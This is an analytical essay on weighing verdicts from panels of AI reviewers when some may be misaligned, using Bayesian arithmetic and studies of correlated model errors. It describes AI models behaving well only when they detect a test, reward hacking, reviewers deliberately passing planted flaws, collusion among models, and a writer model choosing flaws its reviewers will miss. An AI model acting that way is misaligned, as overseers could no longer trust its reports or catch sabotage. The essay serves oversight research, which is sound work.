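# Weighing reports from several AI models when any of them may be misaligned

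## The problem of weighing reports from AI models that may be misaligned

An organisation that relies on AI models to check important work can ask several of them the same question and compare the answers. People do the same with doctors and referees, and it works well when the advisers are honest but fallible. However, some or all of the AI models may be pursuing goals that the organisation does not share, in which case a false answer can be deliberate.

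The overseer is the person or organisation that receives the answers and must decide what to do. The panel is the set of models that the overseer asks about the same matter. A report is what one model gives the overseer, such as a verdict, an answer, a score or a proposed piece of work. An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning several reports into one decision, such as majority vote.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. A misaligned model pursues goals its overseer does not share, and may give false reports to advance them. Such goals can arise without anyone intending them. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and a model can learn to earn the score without doing the intended task, which developers call reward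 hacking.

### Why nobody can certify a given model

The leading AI companies have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). So they have to check models after training, mostly by placing them in many situations and recording what they do. But a model may be able to tell a test from real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this had become more common and had made reliable testing before release harder. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research institute IAPS, points out that a model has a particular reason to look honest if it infers that it must look safe to be released.

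Santos-Grueiro (2026) turns this worry into a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. One model might follow the intended rules everywhere, while another follows them when something in its input suggests a test but may break them otherwise. On every test that carries this signal, the two models produce the same distribution of answers, so no statistic computed from those answers can separate them, however many questions the test contains. Good behaviour on such tests therefore shows only that a model behaves well when tested, which is true of the aligned model but also of others. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the context announced an evaluation; it departed from that behaviour when the context only implied one. Because the behaviour was trained in deliberately, the result shows that such models can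 exist but is little evidence of how common they are. The theorem also applies only to models that can detect the test, and tests can still catch bad behaviour when it does show.

The condition seems to hold partly in practice. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute asked models to sort records of activity into "evaluation" and "deployment". On standard coding tasks, they did little better than chance. But when prompted to try, two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, could distinguish the institute's tests for sabotage of safety research from real use, and the condition matters most for those tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also cites a case in which standard alignment evaluations failed to separate models in commercial use from models that researchers had deliberately trained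 to be misaligned.

Ordinary use can also reveal failures that evaluations before deployment missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that this had happened during limited internal use of a long-running model, and that OpenAI had paused access. Developers therefore publish graded judgements of alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk" and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. An overseer can read that as a low but nonzero probability of misalignment.

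### Models already check other models

Developers have little choice about using models as reviewers because there is so much work to review. Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) that its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that human review had become the bottleneck. It described a system that sends a team of AI agents to read each proposed change to a program. The agents search for bugs in parallel, verify the findings to filter out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. Anthropic runs the system on nearly every change to its own code and leaves approval to a human.

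Engineers marked fewer than 1% of these reviewers' findings as incorrect, which is impressive, but that rate covers only what the agents reported, not the flaws they missed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a retrospective analysis in which an automated review by its model Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers had already missed those bugs, so they were presumably harder to find than most, but the review would still have missed about two thirds of them. By May 2026 Claude was also writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, so much of this review is one family of models checking its own work.

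In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. By August, OpenAI had set up detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

If no single AI reviewer can be certified safe, a panel of them seems like the natural remedy. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) suggests that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify a particular one. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes drawing trustworthy answers from several systems, none of which anyone trusts. The suggestion by Kalai and colleagues depends heavily on the models being developed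 independently.

### Four ways for a report to be false

Suppose five models each read the same proposed change to a program and report it as either "flawed" or "clean". Any flaw is well hidden, so the overseer cannot tell by looking whether there is one. This restriction is realistic. As Kalai and colleagues note, long programs can contain planted weaknesses that are provably hard to detect from the code alone. If the change is flawed, why might one of the models report it as "clean"?

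The model may have missed the flaw through random error, and might have caught it on another run or with the files in a different order.

Models that agree may all be making the same mistake because they share data, methods or design, without any intent to deceive. If five models learned to program from public code in which an insecure practice is common, all five may treat that practice as normal.

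The model may also have seen the weak spot and judged it acceptable because it puts more weight on shipping quickly than the overseer does. Its report is then sincere, but false by the overseer's standard. An overseer can often reveal this kind of value disagreement by asking for facts instead of a verdict, such as which inputs would let an unauthorized user in.

The model may instead have deliberately deceived the overseer. In that case it saw the flaw, understood that the overseer would want to know, and reported "clean" because it wants the flaw in the program. Greater capability tends to reduce oversights, but it doesn't help against deception, since a more capable model is if anything better at choosing which flaw to pass over.

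The overseer receives the same word in all four cases, and even close study may not show which case applies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of an incident at the UK institute, found that several leading models frequently went ahead with an attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between statements and actions depended on the exact question. The investigators thought that the alignment training of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, might have carried over differently to answering questions and to carrying out tasks, but they did not resolve this. Such a mismatch is a reason to distrust a model's reports, but it does not prove that the model lied.

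### What a single report is worth

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability before the evidence arrives. In the example, 10% of proposed changes contain a hidden flaw. Call a model sound if it reports honestly what it finds, and suppose that a sound model catches a flaw 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean changes. (These figures are for illustration. Anthropic's one third suggests that 80% is generous for difficult bugs.)

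If 100 of 1,000 changes have a flaw, a sound model flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 clean ones. Of its 125 alarms, 80 are right, so the probability of a flaw after an alarm is 64%. This revised probability is called the posterior. The model passes the other 875 changes, 20 of which are flawed, so the probability of a flaw after a "clean" report is 2.3%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result and is easier to extend to several models. It is the probability of a given report when there is a flaw, divided by the probability of that report when there is none. For an alarm it is 0.80/0.05, or 16. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 16 gives posterior odds of 16 to 9, which is again 64%. For a "clean" report the ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so the odds of a flaw fall to about a fifth of what they were.

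If we now add a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, and assume that a misaligned model reports "clean" whenever there is a flaw and otherwise behaves like a sound one, the probability that a flawed change gets a "clean" report rises from 0.20 to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The probability of a flaw after such a report rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. This increase is small because a single reviewer would miss a fifth of all flaws even if it were sound. If the flaw later comes to light, the probability that the model was misaligned rises only to 36% (0.10 out of 0.28), so an honest miss is still more likely.

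### Why averaging does not remove deception

Overseers use panels to reduce the remaining doubt to far below 3%, and misalignment begins to matter at this point. In machine learning, an ensemble combines the outputs of several models to do better than any one of them, by letting random errors cancel. If all five models are sound and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a flaw 5.8% of the time, against 20% for a single model, and raises a false alarm on about 0.1% of clean changes. With fifteen such models, the miss rate falls to 0.4%.

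If one of the five models on the panel is misaligned, the majority misses the flaw 18% of the time. If two are misaligned, it misses the flaw 49% of the time. If three are, it always misses the flaw, however skilled the other two are. Enlarging the panel helps only to the extent that the added models are sound.

Errors in the reports don't cancel out, because deception is not scattered at random around the truth. A deceptive model can report accurately on a thousand changes and falsely on the one that matters to its goal, so its average accuracy is high but its error falls where it does the most damage. Testing reports against known facts does not solve this problem either. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a theoretical study of delegating decisions to an AI of unknown alignment, considers an AI whose discoveries could show who will benefit from a medical treatment. The designer can require the AI's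 predictions to fit the established data. A misaligned AI can meet that requirement and still mislead about whatever the data leave open, which is the reason for consulting it.

### Separate failures and a common cause

A majority vote holds up fairly well against one misaligned model, poorly against two and not at all against three. The overseer can't work out how likely each case is from the rate of misalignment alone (say, 10% per model). That also requires the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of sound and misaligned models.

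At one extreme, each of the five models has a 0.1 probability of being misaligned, independently of the others. At the other, all five share a single possible cause of misalignment, such as a flawed training method that all their developers adopted. There is a 0.1 probability that this cause makes all five misaligned, and otherwise none of them are. Any one model is equally likely to be misaligned in both cases.

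| | Independent | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misaligned models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of at least one | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a majority (three or more) | 0.0086 | 0.1 |
| Probability of all five | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The figure of 0.0086 is the sum of the probabilities of exactly three, four and five misaligned models (0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001). The common cause makes a misaligned majority nearly twelve times as likely without changing the rate of misalignment. With independent failures, that rate would have to rise from 10% to about 25% to make a misaligned majority equally likely. But as the second row shows, a common cause makes it less likely that the panel contains any misaligned model, so independent failures are worse for an aggregation rule that a single misaligned model can defeat.

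Real panels presumably lie somewhere between the two columns, and even an unlikely common cause can matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a common cause misaligns every model, and separate failures bring each model's overall rate of misalignment to 10%. The probability of a misaligned majority is then about 2.5%, nearly three times what it would be if all failures were independent.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence about the models themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten research papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). If the papers are treated as ten independent findings, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rest on the same unproven assumption about how such agents work, scheming is much more likely than it looks, even if no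 individual paper contains an error.

An overseer would therefore like to know which column of the table a given panel is closer to, but this is hard to find out. Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. Nobody has a comparable set of models known to be aligned or misaligned in deployment from which to estimate how misalignment clusters across models. The table also leaves out how misaligned models act. Those with separate origins might still collude, which here means acting jointly against the overseer because each expects the others to do the same.

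The overseer of the five models faces three questions. If all five report "clean", how much should that lower the probability of a flaw, given that five honest reviewers or five misaligned ones could give that result? If the reports conflict, what can the overseer learn from that about the change and the models? Which aggregation rule should the overseer adopt before the reports arrive, without knowing which models to trust?

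## What agreement between models is worth

The standard argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. It also assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters err independently. Independence means that, whatever the right answer is, learning that one voter missed it does not change the probability that another did. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd number of voters is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows.

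If five voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. These cases have probabilities of 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. The theorem works because the share of voters who are right tends to get closer to 80% as voters are added, and 80% is more than half.

By the same reasoning, adding voters makes a majority vote less reliable when each voter is right less than half the time. If five honest and independent reviewers each had a one-third chance of catching a bug, roughly the rate in Anthropic's retrospective analysis, a majority would catch it only 21% of the time.

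Condorcet's argument also assumes that voters report what they believe, which a misaligned model may not do. But even models that answer as accurately as they can do not err independently, and researchers have measured how correlated their errors are.

### The effective number of votes

Each vote gets a score of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of one score is s², and r is the average correlation between two voters' scores. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

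The sum of n scores has a variance made up of n individual variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, which average rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent scores has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent votes that would be as precise as the panel:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

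Five models with uncorrelated errors count as five independent votes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they count as 3.6 votes, and at 0.39 they count as just under two. Adding more models at a correlation of 0.39 doesn't help much, because the effective number of votes can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and that limit is about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same definition, taken from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. For r, Kohli averages the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to scores of 0 and 1, over all pairs of judges. The formula can mislead if some pairs are much more correlated than others, so Kohli also computed a version based on the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. On the main dataset, the two versions gave nearly the same answer, 2.18 and 2.16.

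### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection of short reasoning problems. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

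| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted majority accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The predictions come from a simulation. Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for easy, medium and hard items, and then drew each judge's vote independently, using those rates. This accounts for some items being harder for every judge. On MNLI, shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that is easy for people but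 hard for models would still count as evidence of dependence between judges.

The result held when the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels and the randomness of the models' answers were changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated, which lowered the effective number to 1.94. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the effective number was 1.99. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

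Unanimity was still informative, but much less so than if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of all items, so the error rate on unanimous items was roughly a third of a single judge's overall rate. Some of the panel's errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were among the third on which people disagreed most.

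Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by reweighting the votes. Weighting judges by their accuracy closed only 0.2 points of the 22-point gap on MNLI. A method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI but made the panel worse on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI. Changing the weights slightly doesn't correct a mistake that most judges make, and no weights can correct one that all of them make.

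Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for the missing independence seems too strong. Putting all the weight on the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have recovered 6.5 of the 14 missing points. But the overseer would need questions with known answers to identify that judge, and would have to assume that the judge behaves the same way on the questions that matter.

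### Models that share wrong answers

Kohli's nine judges are a small sample. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and their ratings of job applicants. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

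When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Pairs of accurate models were also more likely to share wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these shared features. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An overseer who picks models from different companies may therefore still not get independent opinions.

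This measure is informative when there are several ways to be wrong. In the code change example, a flawed change has only one wrong verdict, so any two models that miss the flaw automatically agree. The overseer would learn more by asking each model to describe what the code does on particular inputs, since five models that give the same incorrect description are unlikely to have reached it independently.

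A measure that only counts agreement also makes accurate models look alike, because they agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. On four-option questions, two such models that each give the right answer 80% probability would both choose it 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected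 agreement is 65.3%. If the observed agreement is 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more similar than chance, and identical, fully confident models score 1.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the marked model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

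Such a judge can favour related models unintentionally, because it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found this effect when judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. A model reviewing code is therefore likely to accept mistakes made by a similar model.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The mistakes of the more capable models were more alike, so a panel of capable models removes a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. This doesn't necessarily mean that capable models fail together more often overall, because they also make fewer mistakes. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and used models that newer ones have since replaced.

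### How often every model fails at once

An overseer who relies on unanimity needs to know how often all the models are wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures this rate for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all the models are wrong on 5% of questions, no vote or other rule that selects one of their answers can be right on more than 95%.

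Of 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to calculate how often this should happen. A standard statistical model with one correlation for all pairs predicted 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the excess is uncertain. On a harder programming test, all 18 models Chen tried failed on 5 of 63 problems.

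The results for multiple-choice questions were much more encouraging. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA, at least one of the 52 models gave the right answer. When Chen gave models 79 of these questions without the answer options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. (A panel of AI judges graded the written answers, so some shared errors in grading are possible here too.) With options, a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it, so at least one model in a large panel usually gets it right by luck. But all the models in a panel can still get a multiple-choice question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 on another multiple-choice test, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same one of the nine wrong options.

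Although a reviewer chooses between only two verdicts, "flawed" and "clean", it has to find the flaw to give the right verdict for a good reason, and that is an open-ended task. A reviewer that finds nothing wrong reports "clean" rather than guessing at random. Chen's results on mathematics and programming are therefore probably a closer match for the review panel than those on GPQA.

Even when some model has the right answer, a majority may not select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

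Chen's data also give some support for mixed panels. Three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The error correlation was 0.42 among the different models and 0.80 among the single model's answers. When Chen combined models of unequal accuracy, the majority vote usually did worse than the best model in the group. So diversity seems to help when it doesn't require the overseer to accept much weaker models.

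An overseer who knows the pairwise correlations exactly still cannot work out from them how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and on every question either exactly one is wrong or all three are, with the four cases equally likely. Any two of the models are then uncorrelated, and the effective number of votes is three, as for independent models. But all three fail together 25% of the time, twice as often as three independent models would. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, again with four equally likely cases, the correlations are still zero but all three never fail together. A low effective number of votes is a useful warning, but a high one does not show that a unanimous answer can be trusted.

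### An older test with human programmers

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions in parallel and acts on the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

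The most famous test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simulated missile-defence system. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases. The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were correct on more than 99.9% of cases.

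Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases if the failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, including two on which eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. The programs that failed together often came from different universities.

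These programmers shared no training data in the sense that language models do, and they still made the same mistakes. Some parts of a problem are difficult for almost anyone who tries to solve it. This weakens the suggestion by Kalai and colleagues that an overseer can rely on independently developed models, because such models may still fail on the same problems. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and didn't show that N-version programming is useless. Its advocates attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it.

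Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent when failure rates are extremely low. Even in the example of the five reviewers, an overseer would need a large number of tests to check this assumption.

### What a unanimous "clean" is worth

As before, 10% of changes have a flaw, a sound model misses 20% of flaws and it raises a false alarm on 5% of clean changes. If all five models are sound and independent, all of them report "clean" on a flawed change with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. They do so on a clean change with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774. The posterior probability of a flaw after five "clean" reports is therefore

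(0.1 × 0.00032) / (0.1 × 0.00032 + 0.9 × 0.774) = 0.000046

which is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. To confirm a rate this low with 95% confidence, the overseer would need about 65,000 changes that the panel had unanimously passed, and would have to establish that none of them had a flaw.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause, such as a shared blind spot or form of misalignment, makes all five models report "clean" regardless of what is in the code. The probability of five "clean" reports becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 = 0.0503 for a flawed change and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.774 = 0.785 for a clean one. The posterior probability of a flaw rises to 0.71%, about 150 times what it was. Even a 1% chance of a common cause would raise it to 0.15%.

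| Models, all reporting "clean" | Probability of a flaw, independent | Probability of a flaw, 5% common cause | Probability that the common cause is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.73% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.022% | 0.69% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.0046% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.000002% | 0.89% | 8.9% |
| 50 | practically zero | 4.3% | 43% |

With the common cause, the probability of a flaw is lowest at four models, and every further "clean" report raises it. Sound reviewers sometimes raise false alarms, so fifty of them would all pass a clean change only 7.7% of the time. When fifty models do agree, the common cause quite likely made them all report "clean". In that case their reports contain no information about the code, and the probability of a flaw is still the prior of 10%. The chance of this is 43%, which leaves a 4.3% chance of a flaw.

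*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the general form of this effect. In one example, witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt never reaches 95% however many witnesses agree, and it begins to fall after the third. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict.

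The decline depends on the sound models' false alarms and on a common cause that makes reports completely uninformative. If sound models never raised false alarms, unanimity among more of them would not be suspicious, and the posterior chance of a flaw would level off at about 0.55% instead of rising again. Gunn and colleagues also note that if the failed measurements still carry a little information, confidence eventually recovers with enough measurements. The more robust lesson is that the common cause limits how far agreement can lower the chance of a flaw. Under these assumptions, agreement among five models reduces that chance from 10% to 0.7%, which is well worth having, but most of the reduction comes from the first three.

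The common cause would also be hard to see in the correlations. Each model would miss 24% of flaws, and any two models' misses would have a correlation of only 0.17. By the formula above, five such models count as three effective votes, much better than Kohli's nine judges. But three independent models with the same error rates would leave a 0.18% chance of a flaw after a unanimous "clean", about a quarter of the chance that these five would leave.

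The 5% is an assumption. Chen's joint failure rates of 5.2% in mathematics and 7.9% in programming suggest that it is not unreasonable for mistakes, but those models were answering difficult problems, and nobody has established the rate for reviewers of ordinary code. The calculation also assumes that flaws are no more frequent when the common cause is present. That may be wrong if the model that wrote the code has the same problem as its reviewers. If half of all changes are flawed when the common cause is present, a change that all five models call clean has a 3.5% chance of being flawed.

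### From shared mistakes to shared misalignment

The studies of language models above measured mistakes, not whether models become misaligned together, so any figure for that is an inference. For misalignment to produce a false unanimous "clean", one cause would have to misalign several models, and those models would have to give the same false report.

The later stages of training are the most plausible shared cause. If several developers reward their models with similar automatic tests, a loophole in those tests could teach all the models the same reward hacking. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly in models that had been through instruction tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a model to follow requests. They call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that the similarity comes partly from the kind of training that also shapes what a model tries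 to do, and not only from the text models learn from at the start. Developers also use AI models to grade other models during training. If many of them used the same grader, any bad behaviour it failed to penalise could survive in all their models.

Models may also be linked by common ancestry. A developer who starts from another company's model or trains on its outputs might copy a hidden tendency along with the abilities. The unexplained match between the Google and Writer models suggests that outsiders can't always tell when models are related.

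Shared safety tests could have a similar effect. Knight and Leveson considered that the faults common to several programs might be the ones most likely to survive debugging and testing, because testing removes the more obvious faults and those specific to one program. If AI companies all screen their models with similar alignment evaluations, the forms of misalignment that remain will tend to be those the evaluations miss, so the models' remaining failures would be more alike even though each model would be safer.

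Deception may also be less correlated between models than mistakes are. Models that overlook a flaw all report "clean" by default, whereas misaligned models may have different goals. A flaw that is useful to one may be useless to another, which would then have no reason to hide it unless the models were colluding. So a panel could contain several misaligned models that rarely lie about the same change.

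However, shared mistakes can make a single misaligned model more dangerous. Suppose the model that writes the code tries to plant a flaw, and all five reviewers are honest. If the writer resembles the reviewers, it may be able to predict what they overlook and choose a flaw that all five will miss. In the extreme case where they miss every flaw, the reviewers unanimously pass all of the flawed changes but, because of false alarms, only 77% of the clean ones. A unanimous "clean" then raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 12.6%.

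## What disagreement between models reveals

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro answered 321 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They disagreed on 64, so even someone without the answer key could be sure that they had made at least 64 errors between them. They gave the same wrong answer on 13 of the other 257, but nobody could have known that without the key.

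Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to evaluate models without an answer key. The method takes only counts of the models' answers and works out which levels of accuracy those counts rule out. It requires no assumptions about how the models work or whether their errors are independent.

### Evaluating models without an answer key

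If two reviewers disagree on 20 of 100 code changes, they have made at least 20 errors between them, so at least one reviewer is wrong on 10 or more. An overseer who requires 95% accuracy from every reviewer then knows, without reading any code, that at least one has missed that standard.

Corrada-Emmanuel's method can work from even less information, just how often each model gave each answer. Suppose a model reviews ten changes and calls four "flawed" and six "clean". (His own ten-question example uses neutral labels.) An evaluation of the model consists of three numbers: how many changes are really flawed, how many of those the model called "flawed", and how many of the clean ones it called "clean". Before the model reports anything, 286 evaluations are possible. For instance, if seven changes are flawed, the model could have caught zero to seven of them and correctly passed zero to three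 of the others, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 combinations. Adding up the combinations for every possible number of flawed changes gives 286.

The model gave four "flawed" reports and six "clean" ones, which rules out most of these evaluations. Between zero and four of the "flawed" reports could be right, and between zero and six of the "clean" ones. These two numbers also determine how many flaws there are, because every flawed change received either a correct "flawed" report or an incorrect "clean" one. So only 5 × 7 = 35 evaluations remain. For example, if there are seven flaws and only one "clean" report is right, the other five "clean" reports went to flawed changes, so the model caught two flaws and could not have caught three.

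The 35 remaining evaluations still include a perfect score and a score of zero, so one model's totals are little evidence of its quality. The method becomes useful with a second model, because the number of flaws has to be the same for both. Suppose the second model calls seven of the same ten changes "flawed" and three "clean". If there are seven or more flaws, the first model caught at most four of them, or 57%. If there are five or fewer, at least five changes are clean, and the second model passed at most three of those, or 60%. If there are six, the first model could have caught four (67%) and the second could have passed three of the four clean changes (75%). So the two models cannot both be more than 67% accurate on both flawed and clean changes, and an overseer's requirement of 70% would trigger an alarm.

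Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader decides which of two AI answers is better or calls a tie. GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators graded all 25. The creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. He reports that the alarm goes off if the overseer requires more than about 46% accuracy on each of the three verdicts.

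However, the counts he prints seem to support only a higher threshold. If the correct verdicts were 6, 15 and 4, the creators could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of them, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Both would be at least two-thirds right on each kind of verdict. No other answer key allows them to do better, so the alarm is certain to go off only if its threshold is above about 67%. An alarm set at 50%, as in his companion paper *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), should not go off on these counts. It can therefore miss a very poor grader, since by his figures GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the pairs that human experts considered ties.

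Comparing totals also misses some disagreements. Suppose two models each call 10 of 20 changes "flawed" but never the same ones. Their totals are identical, but they disagree on every change. For each change, exactly one model is wrong, so their accuracies must add up to 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel describes an extension that detects such cases by comparing the answers question by question.

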